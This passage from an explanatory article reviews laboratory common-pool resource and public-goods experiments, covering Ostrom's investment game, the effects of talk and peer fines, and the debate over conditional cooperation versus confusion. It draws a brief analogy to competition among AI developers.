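# Communication, punishment and cooperation in commons experiments, and what they imply for restraint among AI developers

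## What is a common-pool resource game?

A common-pool resource game is a laboratory experiment in which several people draw on one shared resource and earn real money from what they take. Up to a point, each player earns more by taking more. But whatever one player takes lowers what the resource yields to the others, so a group whose members pursue only their own earnings ends up with less than a group whose members hold back. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have run these games since the early 1980s, mostly to learn how people manage fisheries, forests, groundwater and other resources that many people use and that are hard to close off. Companies racing to build advanced AI may face a similar problem if each gains by moving faster than is good for all of them.

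The games bear on a debate about whether users can manage such resources by themselves. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" for the overuse of shared resources, and many policy analysts concluded that users cannot escape it unless an outside authority imposes rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career collecting evidence against that conclusion. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, pointed to field studies worldwide in which local users had worked out their own arrangements, and to others in which the overuse continued. Field cases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why some users curbed overuse and others did not. In a laboratory, the experimenter can change one rule and hold the others fixed. Ostrom, Walker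 and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, did this with talk and fines, allowing some groups to talk, some to fine one another, and some to do both.

### Common-pool resources and public goods

A common-pool resource is a natural or man-made resource with two properties. It is hard to keep people from using it, and what one user takes is lost to the others. Economists call the second property rivalry, or subtractability. A fishing ground has both properties because boats are hard to keep out and two crews cannot land the same fish.

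Like a common-pool resource, a public good such as a weather forecast is hard to withhold from people who have not paid for it, but one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), treats both properties as matters of degree and uses them to sort goods into four kinds. The other two are private goods such as food, which are rival and easy to withhold, and toll goods such as theatres, which are easy to withhold but which many people can enjoy together. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* keeps "common-pool" for resources that a community can close to outsiders and calls the rest "open-access". The laboratory games fit that narrower sense, since the experimenter fixes who may play.

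Both kinds of good invite free riding, which means benefiting from other people's contributions or restraint without matching them. Free riders contribute too little to a public good or take too much from a common-pool resource. Ostrom adds that they also do harm indirectly, because people who would gladly cut back if others did are unwilling to make that sacrifice when others don't.

### The investment game

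The Indiana experiments used a design called the investment game. Eight people sit at computer terminals. In every round, each receives 10 tokens (25 in a second version) and splits them between two markets. The first market pays a flat 5 cents a token, whatever anyone else does. The second is the common-pool resource. Participants read only about markets in the instructions, but Ostrom compared the tokens to working time, the first market to a factory job at a fixed wage, and the second to harvesting from the commons.

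When the group puts X tokens in total into the resource, it yields 23X − 0.25X² cents; Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, set out the function and its benchmarks. Each player receives a share of this yield in proportion to the tokens he or she put in. A player with e tokens who invests x of them therefore earns, in cents,

5(e − x) + (x/X)(23X − 0.25X²).

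The second term simplifies to x(23 − 0.25X), so every token invested in the resource earns the same return, 23 − 0.25X cents. Each additional token lowers the return on every token by a quarter of a cent, no matter who invests it.

| Tokens in the resource (X) | Return per token, cents | Group's surplus over the 5-cent market, cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 260 |
| 36 | 14 | 324 |
| 64 | 7 | 128 |
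| 72 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 3 | −160 |

The last column shows the surplus, which is what the resource yields beyond the 5 cents that each token invested in it would have earned in the other market. For X tokens, the surplus in cents is 23X − 0.25X² − 5X, or 18X − 0.25X². It peaks at 324 cents when its slope, 18 − 0.5X, is zero, which is at X = 36, an average of 4.5 tokens a player.

A player who cares only about his own earnings and treats the others' choices as fixed maximizes his surplus, x(18 − 0.25X), where X includes his own x. Per token added, a small increase in x earns him 18 − 0.25X cents and loses him 0.25 cents on each of the x tokens he has already invested. He stops when the gain equals the loss, at X + x = 72. The same condition holds for all eight players, so they must all invest the same amount. Then X = 8x, so 9x = 72, and each player invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64. This is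 the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only one if tokens can be divided finely. The group's surplus there is 128 cents, or 39.5% of the maximum.

Experimenters report a group's success as this kind of percentage, called the yield. When players can fine one another, experimenters report the yield both before subtracting fees and fines (gross yield) and after (net yield).

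Ostrom reports that each player in the 10-token version would earn $0.66 a round at the equilibrium and $0.91 at the optimum. With 25 tokens, the equilibrium is still 8 tokens each, but the payoffs are $0.70 and $0.83 because the experimenters halved the pay to keep the two versions comparable.

The gap between 36 and 64 tokens arises because each player bears only part of the loss that an extra token causes. At the optimum of 36, the resource returns 14 cents per token, so a player who moves one more token out of the 5-cent market gains 9 cents. That token also lowers the return on each of the 36 tokens already in the resource by a quarter of a cent, a total loss of 9 cents, so the group breaks even. But the player holds only 4.5 of those tokens and bears about 1 cent of the loss, while the other seven players bear nearly 8. At 64 tokens, the gain from adding another has shrunk to 2 cents,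 which equals the player's loss on his own 8 tokens, so he has no reason to add more. Each further token would also cost the other players 14 cents.

Players with more tokens can gain more by overinvesting. Suppose seven players each invest 4.5 tokens. If the eighth has 10 tokens and invests them all, her surplus rises from 40.5 cents to 76, and each of the others' falls to 34. If she has 25, her best choice is to invest about 20, which raises her surplus to more than 102 cents and lowers each of the others' to 23. The larger endowment also makes heavy losses possible when everyone overinvests. If all eight players invested 25 tokens, the return would be minus 27 cents a token.

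Restraint can benefit a group even if only some players practise it. Buckley and colleagues calculate what happens when some players form a coalition and fix their joint investment first, and the others then respond selfishly. In the 10-token game, a coalition of six invests 24 tokens, the two outsiders invest everything they have, and the group still gets 95% of the possible surplus. Each coalition member makes 28 cents, well above the 16 cents of the Nash equilibrium, though each outsider makes 70. In the 25-token game, the outsiders have enough tokens to replace most of the investment the coalition withholds, and the group gets 48% of the possible surplus. This assumes that coalition members can bind themselves to their agreed investment, but the basic game gives them no way to do so.

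### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from a simpler game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round. A player could keep tokens or pay them into a common project, and every token in the project returned 0.4 to each of the four members, whoever had paid it in. A player who contributes g tokens, in a group that contributes G in total, earns

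20 − g + 0.4G.

If everyone keeps everything, each player ends the round with 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44, made up of the 20 kept and 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the project, and the contributors get 24 each.

A player who puts a token in the project gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do, even though the group as a whole gains 0.6. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is best against every possible choice by the others. The commons game has no such strategy. A player who expects the other seven to invest 56 tokens in total should invest 8, and one who expects 72 or more should invest nothing. Players therefore have to guess at one another's plans, and a low investment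 may come from generosity or from expecting the others to invest heavily.

Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, argue that the fundamental difference between a public goods game and a commons game is rivalry, not just the constant return in the first and the falling return in the second. They built a version of each game with curved payoffs and the same group optimum, and the two still had different Nash equilibria. The equilibria differed because a public good pays all members alike, while in a commons a player who puts in more takes a larger share of a pot that others are also drawing on. Results from one game can be evidence about the other, but they need careful interpretation.

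### Request games

Many commons experiments, including most of those since about 2000, use a different design called the request game. A pool holds a fixed number of tokens, and each player asks for some. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, everyone receives what they asked for; otherwise, nobody gets anything.

With a pool of 80 tokens and four players, requests of 20 each use the pool fully, and no player can do better alone, since requesting one more token would leave everyone with nothing. The group's best outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which it never is in the investment game. But there are many other equilibria. Requests of 50, 10, 10 and 10 are one. Another is for all four players to request 80 and get nothing, because no player can bring the total down to 80 by changing only their own request. The one-round request game is a coordination problem, in which the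 players need to settle on the same division and trust one another to stick to it. In some versions, the pool regrows between rounds from whatever the players leave in it, which brings back a conflict between taking tokens now and having some to take later. In the standard investment game, the resource starts afresh each round, so overuse does no lasting damage.

The difference matters for the study of cheap talk, which is free, non-binding communication. Ostrom notes that economists expect cheap talk to help in coordination games, where a player who announces a plan usually has reason to carry it out. Success after discussion is therefore consistent with standard theory in a one-round request game, but contradicts it in the investment game.

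### What theory predicts about talk and fines

Standard theory assumes that players are rational, care only about their own money, and all know this about one another. Suppose a player in the investment game promises to invest 4.5 tokens. If the others believe her and hold back, her best response is to invest much more. A player who planned to cheat would make the same promise as one who didn't, so the promise carries no information and nobody should act on it. The theory therefore predicts that the group will invest 64 tokens whether or not players can talk.

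Repeating the game does not restore cooperation if everyone knows when it will end. In the last of ten rounds, there are no later rounds to influence, so everyone plays as if the game were being played once. In the ninth round, players know what will happen in the tenth and can't change it, so they have no reason for restraint either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first.

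The same reasoning predicts that selfish players will not fine each other. Peer punishment means paying a fee to reduce another player's earnings. In the last round, a selfish player gains nothing by paying the fee and so does not punish. The others foresee this and ignore the threat, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round, as it did for cooperation. Even if a fine did improve later behaviour, the whole group would share the benefit while the punisher alone paid the fee, so each player would rather free-ride by leaving the punishing to someone else.

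Fehr and Gächter built their experiment to meet these conditions and told players that there would be exactly ten rounds. They point out that players in the Indiana experiments with fines did not know the number of rounds, stayed in the same group and could acquire individual reputations, all of which might give even a selfish person a reason to cooperate or punish. Ostrom still applies the prediction for finitely repeated games to her experiments. Her subjects knew that a session would last at most two hours, and in theory a known limit is enough, because the induction can start from the last possible round. But probably few people at a terminal reason this way, so the fixed ten rounds are a cleaner test.

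The conclusion changes when the number of rounds has no known limit. Suppose there is some probability of another round after each round of the public goods game, and each player follows a "grim trigger" strategy, contributing everything until someone fails to and nothing from then on. A player who free rides gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). Free riding therefore brings no net gain if the players can expect at least one more round on average, which means a continuation probability of at least one half. In the investment game, where the penalty is a return to 8 tokens each, the same calculation gives a minimum probability of about 59% in the 10-token version and 72% in the 25-token version, where the temptation is greater.

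These are instances of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. If the future matters enough to the players, almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than the one-round equilibrium can itself be an equilibrium. Examples include investing 36 tokens each in every round, investing 50, or a lopsided arrangement in which two players take most of the harvest. Investing 64 tokens in every round also remains an equilibrium, since a player who expects no restraint from the others gains nothing by showing it. Indefinite repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. The players still have to choose among equilibria, and talking might help even selfish players do that. The theory also relies on a harsh penalty, the grim trigger, in which one breach ends cooperation permanently for innocent and guilty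 players alike. Ostrom reports that her subjects were willing to punish but did not use grim triggers.

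## What did the first commons experiments find?

The Indiana group tested whether talk and fines make a difference by letting players get used to the investment game without them and then changing the rules. *Communication in a Commons* (Ostrom and Walker, 1989) reported experiments with talk. Ostrom and colleagues added fines in their 1992 article, and Ostrom, Gardner and Walker collected the series in a book, *Rules, games, and common-pool resources* (1994).

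The players were students with some experience of such experiments. They earned $15 to $25 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes, and each had a table showing what any combination of choices would pay. After every round, they saw how many tokens the group had invested in total, but not how many each player had invested. The experimenters chose groups of eight partly so that players could not work out one another's choices from the total.

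Two of Ostrom's later summaries of the series, her 1999 review and Ostrom (2002) in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, rely on the 1994 book, but some of their averages differ. Yields below are percentages of the maximum surplus, and a breach is an investment above the agreed amount.

| Treatment | Tokens each | Yield in Ostrom's 1999 review | Yield in Ostrom's 2002 chapter | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
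| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | 34% | – |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | 21% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 99% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 73% | 13% |
| One discussion | 25 | – | 55% | 25% |
| Fines alone | 25 | 39% gross, gain lost after costs | 37% gross, 9% net | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85% gross, 69% net | 85% gross, 67% net | – |
| Groups that chose to have fines | 25 | 93% gross | 93% gross, 90% net | 4% |
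| Groups that declined fines | 25 | 56% | – | 42% |

### Without talk or fines

Players overused the resource, as theory predicted, but their individual choices did not match the theory. Few invested the predicted 8 tokens, and in many sessions nobody followed the equilibrium strategy. Investment rose until the return dropped sharply, then fell, then rose again. Players later told the experimenters that they had used rules of thumb. According to Ostrom (2005), one was to invest more when the last return was above 5 cents a token and less when it was below that. Some players with 10 tokens invested all of them whenever the last return was above 5 cents. If all eight players do this, they invest 80 tokens, the return falls to 3 cents, they all cut back, and the cycle starts again.

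The same rule may explain why groups did so much worse with 25 tokens each. Players who follow it stop adjusting only when the resource pays exactly 5 cents per token, which happens at a group total of 72 tokens. The surplus there is zero. A group with 10 tokens each can overshoot that total by at most 8 tokens, but a group with 25 each can overshoot it by 128. Overshooting also loses more than undershooting gains: the group loses 460 cents at 20 tokens above 72 and gains only 260 at 20 below. Ostrom writes that game theory has no explanation for the cycles or for the gap between the two versions. But she describes a 1997 simulation in which Peter Deadman reproduced both, using software agents that followed rules of thumb like the players' own.

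Averages over a whole session also hide a trend. Buckley and colleagues reanalysed the book's data from the silent groups, three with each endowment. The 10-token groups invested about 61 tokens a round in the first five rounds and about 65 after that. The 25-token groups started at about 75 and fell to 65 by rounds 16–20, while their yield rose from −21.5% to 34%. Both therefore ended close to the predicted 64 tokens. An average yield that gives more weight to later rounds will be higher, which may be why Ostrom reports −3% in one summary and 21% in the other. She does not say which rounds either figure covers.

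### Talk

In the sessions with repeated talk, players first played ten rounds in silence. The experimenters then announced that the group would meet before every remaining round. At each meeting, players left their terminals, sat in a circle and discussed which total investment would earn the most and how much each person should invest. They then went back and invested in private.

Nothing enforced these agreements. The screen still showed only totals, so a group could see that someone had invested too much but not who. Players scolded the unknown offender anyway. Ostrom quotes one complaint, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reports that such remarks alone often brought offenders back into line.

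Talk worked almost perfectly in the four groups whose players had 10 tokens each. In Buckley's reanalysis, their yield was about 30% in the silent rounds and 97% in the first five rounds with talk, and all four groups captured the entire surplus in the last five rounds. Players broke an agreement 19 times in 368 opportunities.

Six groups played with 25 tokens each, and their results were less stable. Their yield averaged −1% of the maximum in the rounds without communication, then 71%, 79% and 62% in successive blocks of five rounds with communication. Players broke agreements 13% of the time, by an average of 3.3 tokens. In the last block, the standard deviation across the six groups was 41 percentage points. Given the 62% average and the 100% ceiling, at least one group must have yielded about a quarter of the maximum or less.

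Breaches do much more damage when players have more to invest. Suppose all eight players agree to invest 4.5 tokens each, and one invests all their tokens instead. If each player has 10 tokens, the group's yield falls only from 100% to 98%. If each has 25, it falls to 68%, or to −30% if a second player does the same. The near-perfect yields in the 10-token game are therefore partly due to how little a single breach reduces the yield, though the low rate of breaches shows that players mostly kept their word.

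The published averages for the 25-token sessions with repeated talk come from different samples. Buckley and colleagues point out that the 1992 article covers three sessions and the 1994 book covers six. The book's six sessions average about 70% over all fifteen rounds with talk. Ostrom gives two figures in the same chapter, 62% in the text and 73% in a table, without reconciling them. The 62% matches the average for the last five rounds of the six sessions, and the 73% is closer to their average for all fifteen.

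A single discussion was less effective. Groups whose players had 25 tokens each, and who met only once, averaged 55%, and players broke agreements 25% of the time. Groups that met before every round could respond to a breach and renew the agreement.

Talk in these sessions was free, but outside the laboratory someone has to organise the meeting. Ostrom and Walker therefore ran three experiments in which a group could talk only if its members voluntarily contributed enough money. This created another free-rider problem, since a player who paid nothing could still join a discussion that others had funded. In all three, groups had difficulty raising the money, which made it harder to agree on a plan or deal with people who broke one. But every group paid for some talk, and yields averaged around 80%, against 34% without communication.

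### Fines

The experimenters tested fines only in the 25-token game, where breaches had been more common. They also changed the screen so that, from the first round, it listed each player's investment beside a computer number unrelated to where the player sat. After ten rounds, players learned that they could pay a fee to fine someone else. Fees ranged from 5 to 20 cents across the sessions, and fines from 10 to 80 cents. Several players could fine the same person in one round. Fined players learned from a written note how much they had lost, but not who had fined them.

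Players fined each other many times, although theory predicts no fines at all. They did so more often when the fee for doing so was low and when it bought a larger fine. Most fines went to the heaviest investors, but some went to players who had invested less than the others. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge". Players who had been fined for investing heavily did not know who had fined them, so they fined low investors as the most likely culprits. Ostrom counts only a few such cases, so revenge was probably a small part of the total cost.

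That total cost was large. In the 2002 summary, groups that could fine but not talk had a gross yield of 37% and a net yield of 9%, so fees and fines used up about three-quarters of what the group gained from the resource. Whether fines left these groups worse off depends on the comparison, since a net yield of 9% is slightly better than −3% and clearly worse than 21%. Players could not fine anyone until round 11, so the best comparison is with rounds 11–20 of the silent groups, where the average yield was about 25%. Compared with that average, fines raised the gross yield by about 12 points and lowered the net yield by about 16. The comparison uses only three silent groups, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

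Fines worked much better after a discussion. Groups that met once and could then fine one another had a gross yield of 85%, compared with 55% for groups that met once and had no fines. After subtracting the costs of fining, the advantage was between 12 and 14 points. That left the groups with fines at about the same level as groups that had no fines but could talk before every round, whose yield was 62% or 73%. These results give a group that can keep meeting little reason to add fines of this kind.

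Even the advantage over a single discussion may not come entirely from the fines. Players who could fine one another could also see how much each person had invested, while players who could only talk saw only totals. Some may have kept their promises because everyone could see their choices, even if nobody could tell which person in the room had made which choice.

### Fines that groups chose

In the field, people who share a resource usually devise their own penalties. To imitate this, the experimenters brought back people who had already played both the bare game and the game with fines. Each group of eight met face to face to discuss how much to invest and how large the fees and fines should be, and decided by majority vote whether to have fines.

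Four of the six groups adopted fines, which they set at 10 cents to $1. Their gross yield was 93%, and players broke agreements 4% of the time. Fees and fines reduced their yield by 3 points, compared with 16 to 18 points in the groups that talked once and then used the experimenters' fines. The two groups that declined fines averaged a 56% yield, and their members broke agreements 42% of the time.

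Ostrom concludes that groups can get close to the best possible result by making and enforcing their own agreements, and the four successful groups show that this can happen. But the gap in yield between the groups that chose fines (93%) and those that declined them (56%) does not measure the effect of choosing fines, because the groups were not assigned at random. Players who trusted one another and agreed easily on a plan may also have found it easier to agree on penalties, and might have done well without them. The groups that declined fines broke agreements more often than other groups that talked once and had no fines, but their yield was about the same (56% compared with 55%).

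Counting all six groups avoids the selection problem, because it measures the effect of offering the choice, whatever each group then decides. With each group weighted equally, the average is about 81% gross and 79% net. The net figure is still about 10 points higher than the 67% to 69% that groups earned with one discussion and the experimenters' fines. But the recalled players had already seen how much money fines could waste, and that experience alone might explain the difference. Later experiments on chosen rules dealt with these problems more directly.

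### Small samples and a fixed order

Players in a group respond to one another, so each group of eight counts as one observation. The samples are therefore small. Three silent groups played with 10 tokens per player and three with 25. Among the groups that talked, four played with 10 tokens per player and six with 25. Another six groups voted on fines.

The effect of repeated talk is still large enough to detect. When each player had 10 tokens, the averages and spreads in Buckley's reanalysis imply that all four talking groups had higher yields in rounds 11–15 than any of the three silent groups. If talk made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, the chance of that would be 1 in 35. When each player had 25 tokens, all six talking groups had higher yields than any of the three silent groups in rounds 16–20. Under the same assumptions, the chance of that would be 1 in 84.

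The order of the treatments could also have inflated the apparent effect of talk, because the silent rounds always came first and players might have improved simply by learning the game. With 10 tokens each, the silent groups' yield stayed at about 36% from round 6 onwards, so learning cannot explain the talking groups' rise to nearly 100%. With 25 tokens each, the silent groups did improve, reaching 17% in rounds 11–15 and 34% in rounds 16–20. Comparing the talking groups only with their own earlier rounds would therefore overstate the effect of talk. But the talking groups were still ahead of the silent groups by 54 percentage points in rounds 11–15 and 45 in rounds 16–20.

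It is less clear that the effect lasts in the 25-token game. In the last five rounds, results varied so much between the six groups that Buckley and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the average yield from the yield of about 40% at the Nash equilibrium (p = 0.25). With only six groups, this result is weak evidence that there was no difference, but the sessions also do not establish how long unenforced agreements last when each player can do a lot of damage.

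Rocco and Warglien (1995), whose work Ostrom describes, soon repeated part of the series. They ran the same game with and without face-to-face talk and found results very similar to the original ones in both conditions.

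## Why do players cooperate without enforcement?

The Indiana players mostly kept their agreements, though nobody could enforce them. Ostrom explained such behaviour by reciprocity, trust and reputation. In her account, many people hold back if they expect others to do the same, and they base that expectation on what they know of the others' past conduct. When a few people start by cooperating, the rest learn to trust them and more people reciprocate, which makes a reputation for keeping one's word more valuable. But each disappointment can also lower trust and lead to another.

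Trust here is a belief about what others will do, and reciprocity is a way of responding to them. A committed reciprocator may contribute nothing if she expects others to contribute nothing. An altruist cares about other people's earnings however they behave. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) notes that "warm glow", the pleasure of giving, also does not depend on what others do. Reputation can motivate even a selfish player, if a good reputation leads others to treat him better. A single contribution in an ordinary game could come from any of these motives.

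### Measuring reciprocity

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured reciprocity separately from trust. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave them the public goods game from Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment. Each student chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. Each also filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much he or she would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was taken from the row of the table that matched the average of the other three members' ordinary contributions, so an entry in any row could cost the student real money.

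A student who fills in the row for 15 tokens does not have to guess whether the others will give 15, so the answer does not depend on trust. The students also played only once and anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect. A selfish player would enter 0 in every row, and an altruist who ignores others' behaviour would enter the same positive number in every row. A conditional cooperator would enter higher numbers in the rows where others give more.

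Half the students (22) were conditional cooperators, and 13 (30%) were free riders who entered 0 throughout. Six gave more as the others' average contribution rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further. One of the remaining three always gave one token. Only four students matched the others exactly in every row. When conditional cooperators departed from an exact match, they mostly gave less, and just 11.9% of their entries were above the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias.

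The pattern also appears in larger samples. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and classified them all by the same rules. Conditional cooperation was the most common type, free riding was frequent, and people who gave a fixed amount above the minimum were very rare. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, put the average share of conditional cooperators in that review at 62%. Among their own 845 participants in Lausanne, 76% were conditional cooperators and 10% were free riders. Shares vary widely between samples, and to some extent between countries. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports 44% conditional cooperators and 25% free riders. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the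 Public Goods Game* (2025) reports 80% and 7% among 265 Hungarians, who answered hypothetical questions for no money.

The label "conditional cooperator" is also broad, since it covers anyone whose contributions rise with the others', however slowly. In the Hungarian survey, 43% of respondents matched the others exactly and another 17% always gave at least as much. But 14% never gave more than the others and usually gave less, and *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies* proposes calling them conditional free riders.

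Whether a person cooperates also depends on the stakes. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* describes games in which one player chose after seeing a partner's choice. Most of these second movers changed their strategy from one game to another. They returned cooperation more often when cheating would have gained them less, and when it would have reduced their partner's payoff more.

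Researchers have also measured trust and reputation separately. *The determinants of trust*, a study of representative samples in six OECD countries, measured reciprocity with a contribution table and trust with a trust game. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The game measures trust imperfectly because a generous sender may not expect anything back. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* studies reputation by comparing help that people give in private with help that could affect how others treat them later.

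The investment game would be a poor way to measure reciprocity. When the other players invest heavily, a selfish player should invest less, but a reciprocator invests more because the others have abandoned restraint. A player with both motives might not change their investment at all.

### Why contributions decay

Contributions fall from round to round in almost all repeated public goods games, and Fischbacher and colleagues used their results to suggest why. In a hypothetical group of three conditional cooperators and one free rider, each conditional cooperator expects the others to give what they gave on average in the last round, and contributes 90% of that. In the first round, all three expect an average of 10 tokens, so they give 9 each, while the free rider gives nothing. Each conditional cooperator then sees that the other members gave 9, 9 and 0, an average of 6, and contributes 5.4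 in the second round.

| Round | What each conditional cooperator expects from the others | What he or she gives | What the others actually give, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Contributions fall by 40% a round, and by round 10 they are below a tenth of a token. The free rider causes most of this decline. If a fourth conditional cooperator of the same kind took his place, contributions would fall by only 10% a round and would still be about 3.5 tokens each in round 10. Even if the three other players matched the average exactly, the free rider's presence would bring their contributions down from 10 tokens to about a quarter of a token by round 10. If players revised their expectations only partway after each round, contributions would fall more slowly but still toward zero.

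Nobody in this example becomes more selfish or learns anything new about the rules. The conditional cooperators would keep giving 9 tokens if they expected 10 from the others. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that free riding will be widespread among anonymous players even when most are conditional cooperators.

Experiments with programmed partners confirm that people respond to how others treat them. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, cooperation stayed high when the partner copied the participant's previous move, and fell when the partner chose at random. Even a selfish player might cooperate with a partner that copies, because defecting would bring retaliation. But participants also cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated, which they could have exploited without penalty, than with the random one.

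### Is it reciprocity or confusion?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew of the University of Lausanne, Stuart West of Oxford and several co-authors argue instead that most players want to earn as much as they can but do not realize at first that keeping their tokens earns the most. On this view, contributions fall mainly because players learn this, rather than because other players disappoint them.

One way to test whether players contribute out of kindness or confusion is to replace the other players with computers. A computer has no use for money, so someone who understands the game has no reason to contribute, even if they care about other people. Houser and Kurzban (2002) compared games with human and computer partners in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, and concluded that confusion accounted for about half of all cooperation in the standard game. Confusion also declined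 over the rounds by enough to explain the whole fall in contributions.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, then applied the test to the contribution table and found the same types, including conditional cooperators, when people played with computers. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income also cooperated more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 845 participants, who each filled in one table for human partners and one for computers that contributed at random. Although participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were playing only with a computer, 83% still contributed something in that case. The average contribution was 6.0 tokens with computers and 6.8 with humans. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers.

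Burton-Chellew and colleagues suggest that confused players raise their contributions in step with a computer's because many people mistake the game for one in which contributing is profitable if enough others do it. The table may add to the problem, since its 21 rows may prompt players to give a different answer in each.

The 7% figure understates how many people care about their partners, because it excludes everyone who gave a lot to humans and a little to computers. But the average contributions with humans and with computers do not depend on that cutoff, and they differ by less than one token in 20. Habit could explain some of this similarity, since people who have learned to match others in daily life may do so without thinking, even with a machine. Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that the same habit could then be at work in anonymous games with humans, and the table would still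 not measure a considered concern for others.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested the explanation for the decline. They had 616 people play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some players saw only what the others had contributed, which is the information conditional cooperators need, and some saw only their own earnings, which is the information confused players need. Contributions fell faster among those who saw earnings, by 1.7 percentage points a round, or nearly 14 points over the game. These players could work out the others' average contribution from their own earnings, so conditional cooperators among them could still react to it. But conditional cooperators disappointed by low contributions should have reacted at least as strongly when they saw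 those contributions directly. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 games.

Other researchers doubt that learning alone explains the contributions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, compared the standard game with one in which players had only limited information. They found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies* cites a more direct test, a 2023 experiment by Granulo and colleagues. The experimenters told some players which choice was best for themselves and which was best for the group, and those players contributed as much as the players they had not told.

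The dispute then moved to *PNAS*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training and required them to pass a quiz before starting. These players gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed. By Wang's measure, at most 4% still misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that this share depended on the question asked. Wang had asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had asked whether the best amount depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no, but 74% of the participants in Wang's second experiment got this wrong after passing the quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström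 (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training, and that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers.

These objections undermine the claim that training had removed confusion, but they do not explain why people gave more to humans than to computers. Confusion about payoffs alone would not predict that difference.

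In *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of effect in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the public goods game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Participants never met the same partner twice. A player facing a cooperator earned 2 units by cooperating and 4 by defecting.

| Partners | Share of choices to cooperate |
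|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 14.3% |
| Always cooperate, but participants do not know this | 31.3% |
| Always cooperate, and participants know this | 32.8% |
| Always cooperate, and participants know they are bots | 17.3% |

Cooperation fell by almost half when participants knew that they were playing with bots. Confusion about the payoffs should not depend on whether the partner is a person, so it is unlikely to explain the drop. The bot condition used different participants, who scored lower on a test of concern for others that they took after the game. They may already have been more selfish, or playing with bots may have lowered their scores. But the gap in cooperation remained among people whom the test classed as prosocial, who cooperated 48% of the time with supposed humans and 28% with known bots. People who knew that their human partner would cooperate still defected two-thirds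 of the time, so distrust was not the only reason for defecting.

Conditional cooperation also persists after long practice. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* followed 94 people who each made about 3,700 choices over 400 games. With experience, most began to defect earlier in each game, as learning or backward induction would suggest. A significant minority kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, and after that many choices they can hardly have misunderstood the payoffs.

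Confusion can also reduce cooperation. Fosgaard and Wengström point out that some players misjudge what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves.

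## Why does non-binding talk work, and when does it fail?

Talk could raise cooperation by correcting mistakes about what is best for the group. It also lets players settle on a plan, exchange promises and judge who is likely to keep them, and it may make strangers feel they belong together. Once play has begun, players can praise those who keep to the plan and rebuke those who don't. The Indiana groups could do all of this, so we can't tell from their success which part mattered. Researchers later tried to find out by restricting what players could say, when they could say it and what they could see.

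### How large is the effect?

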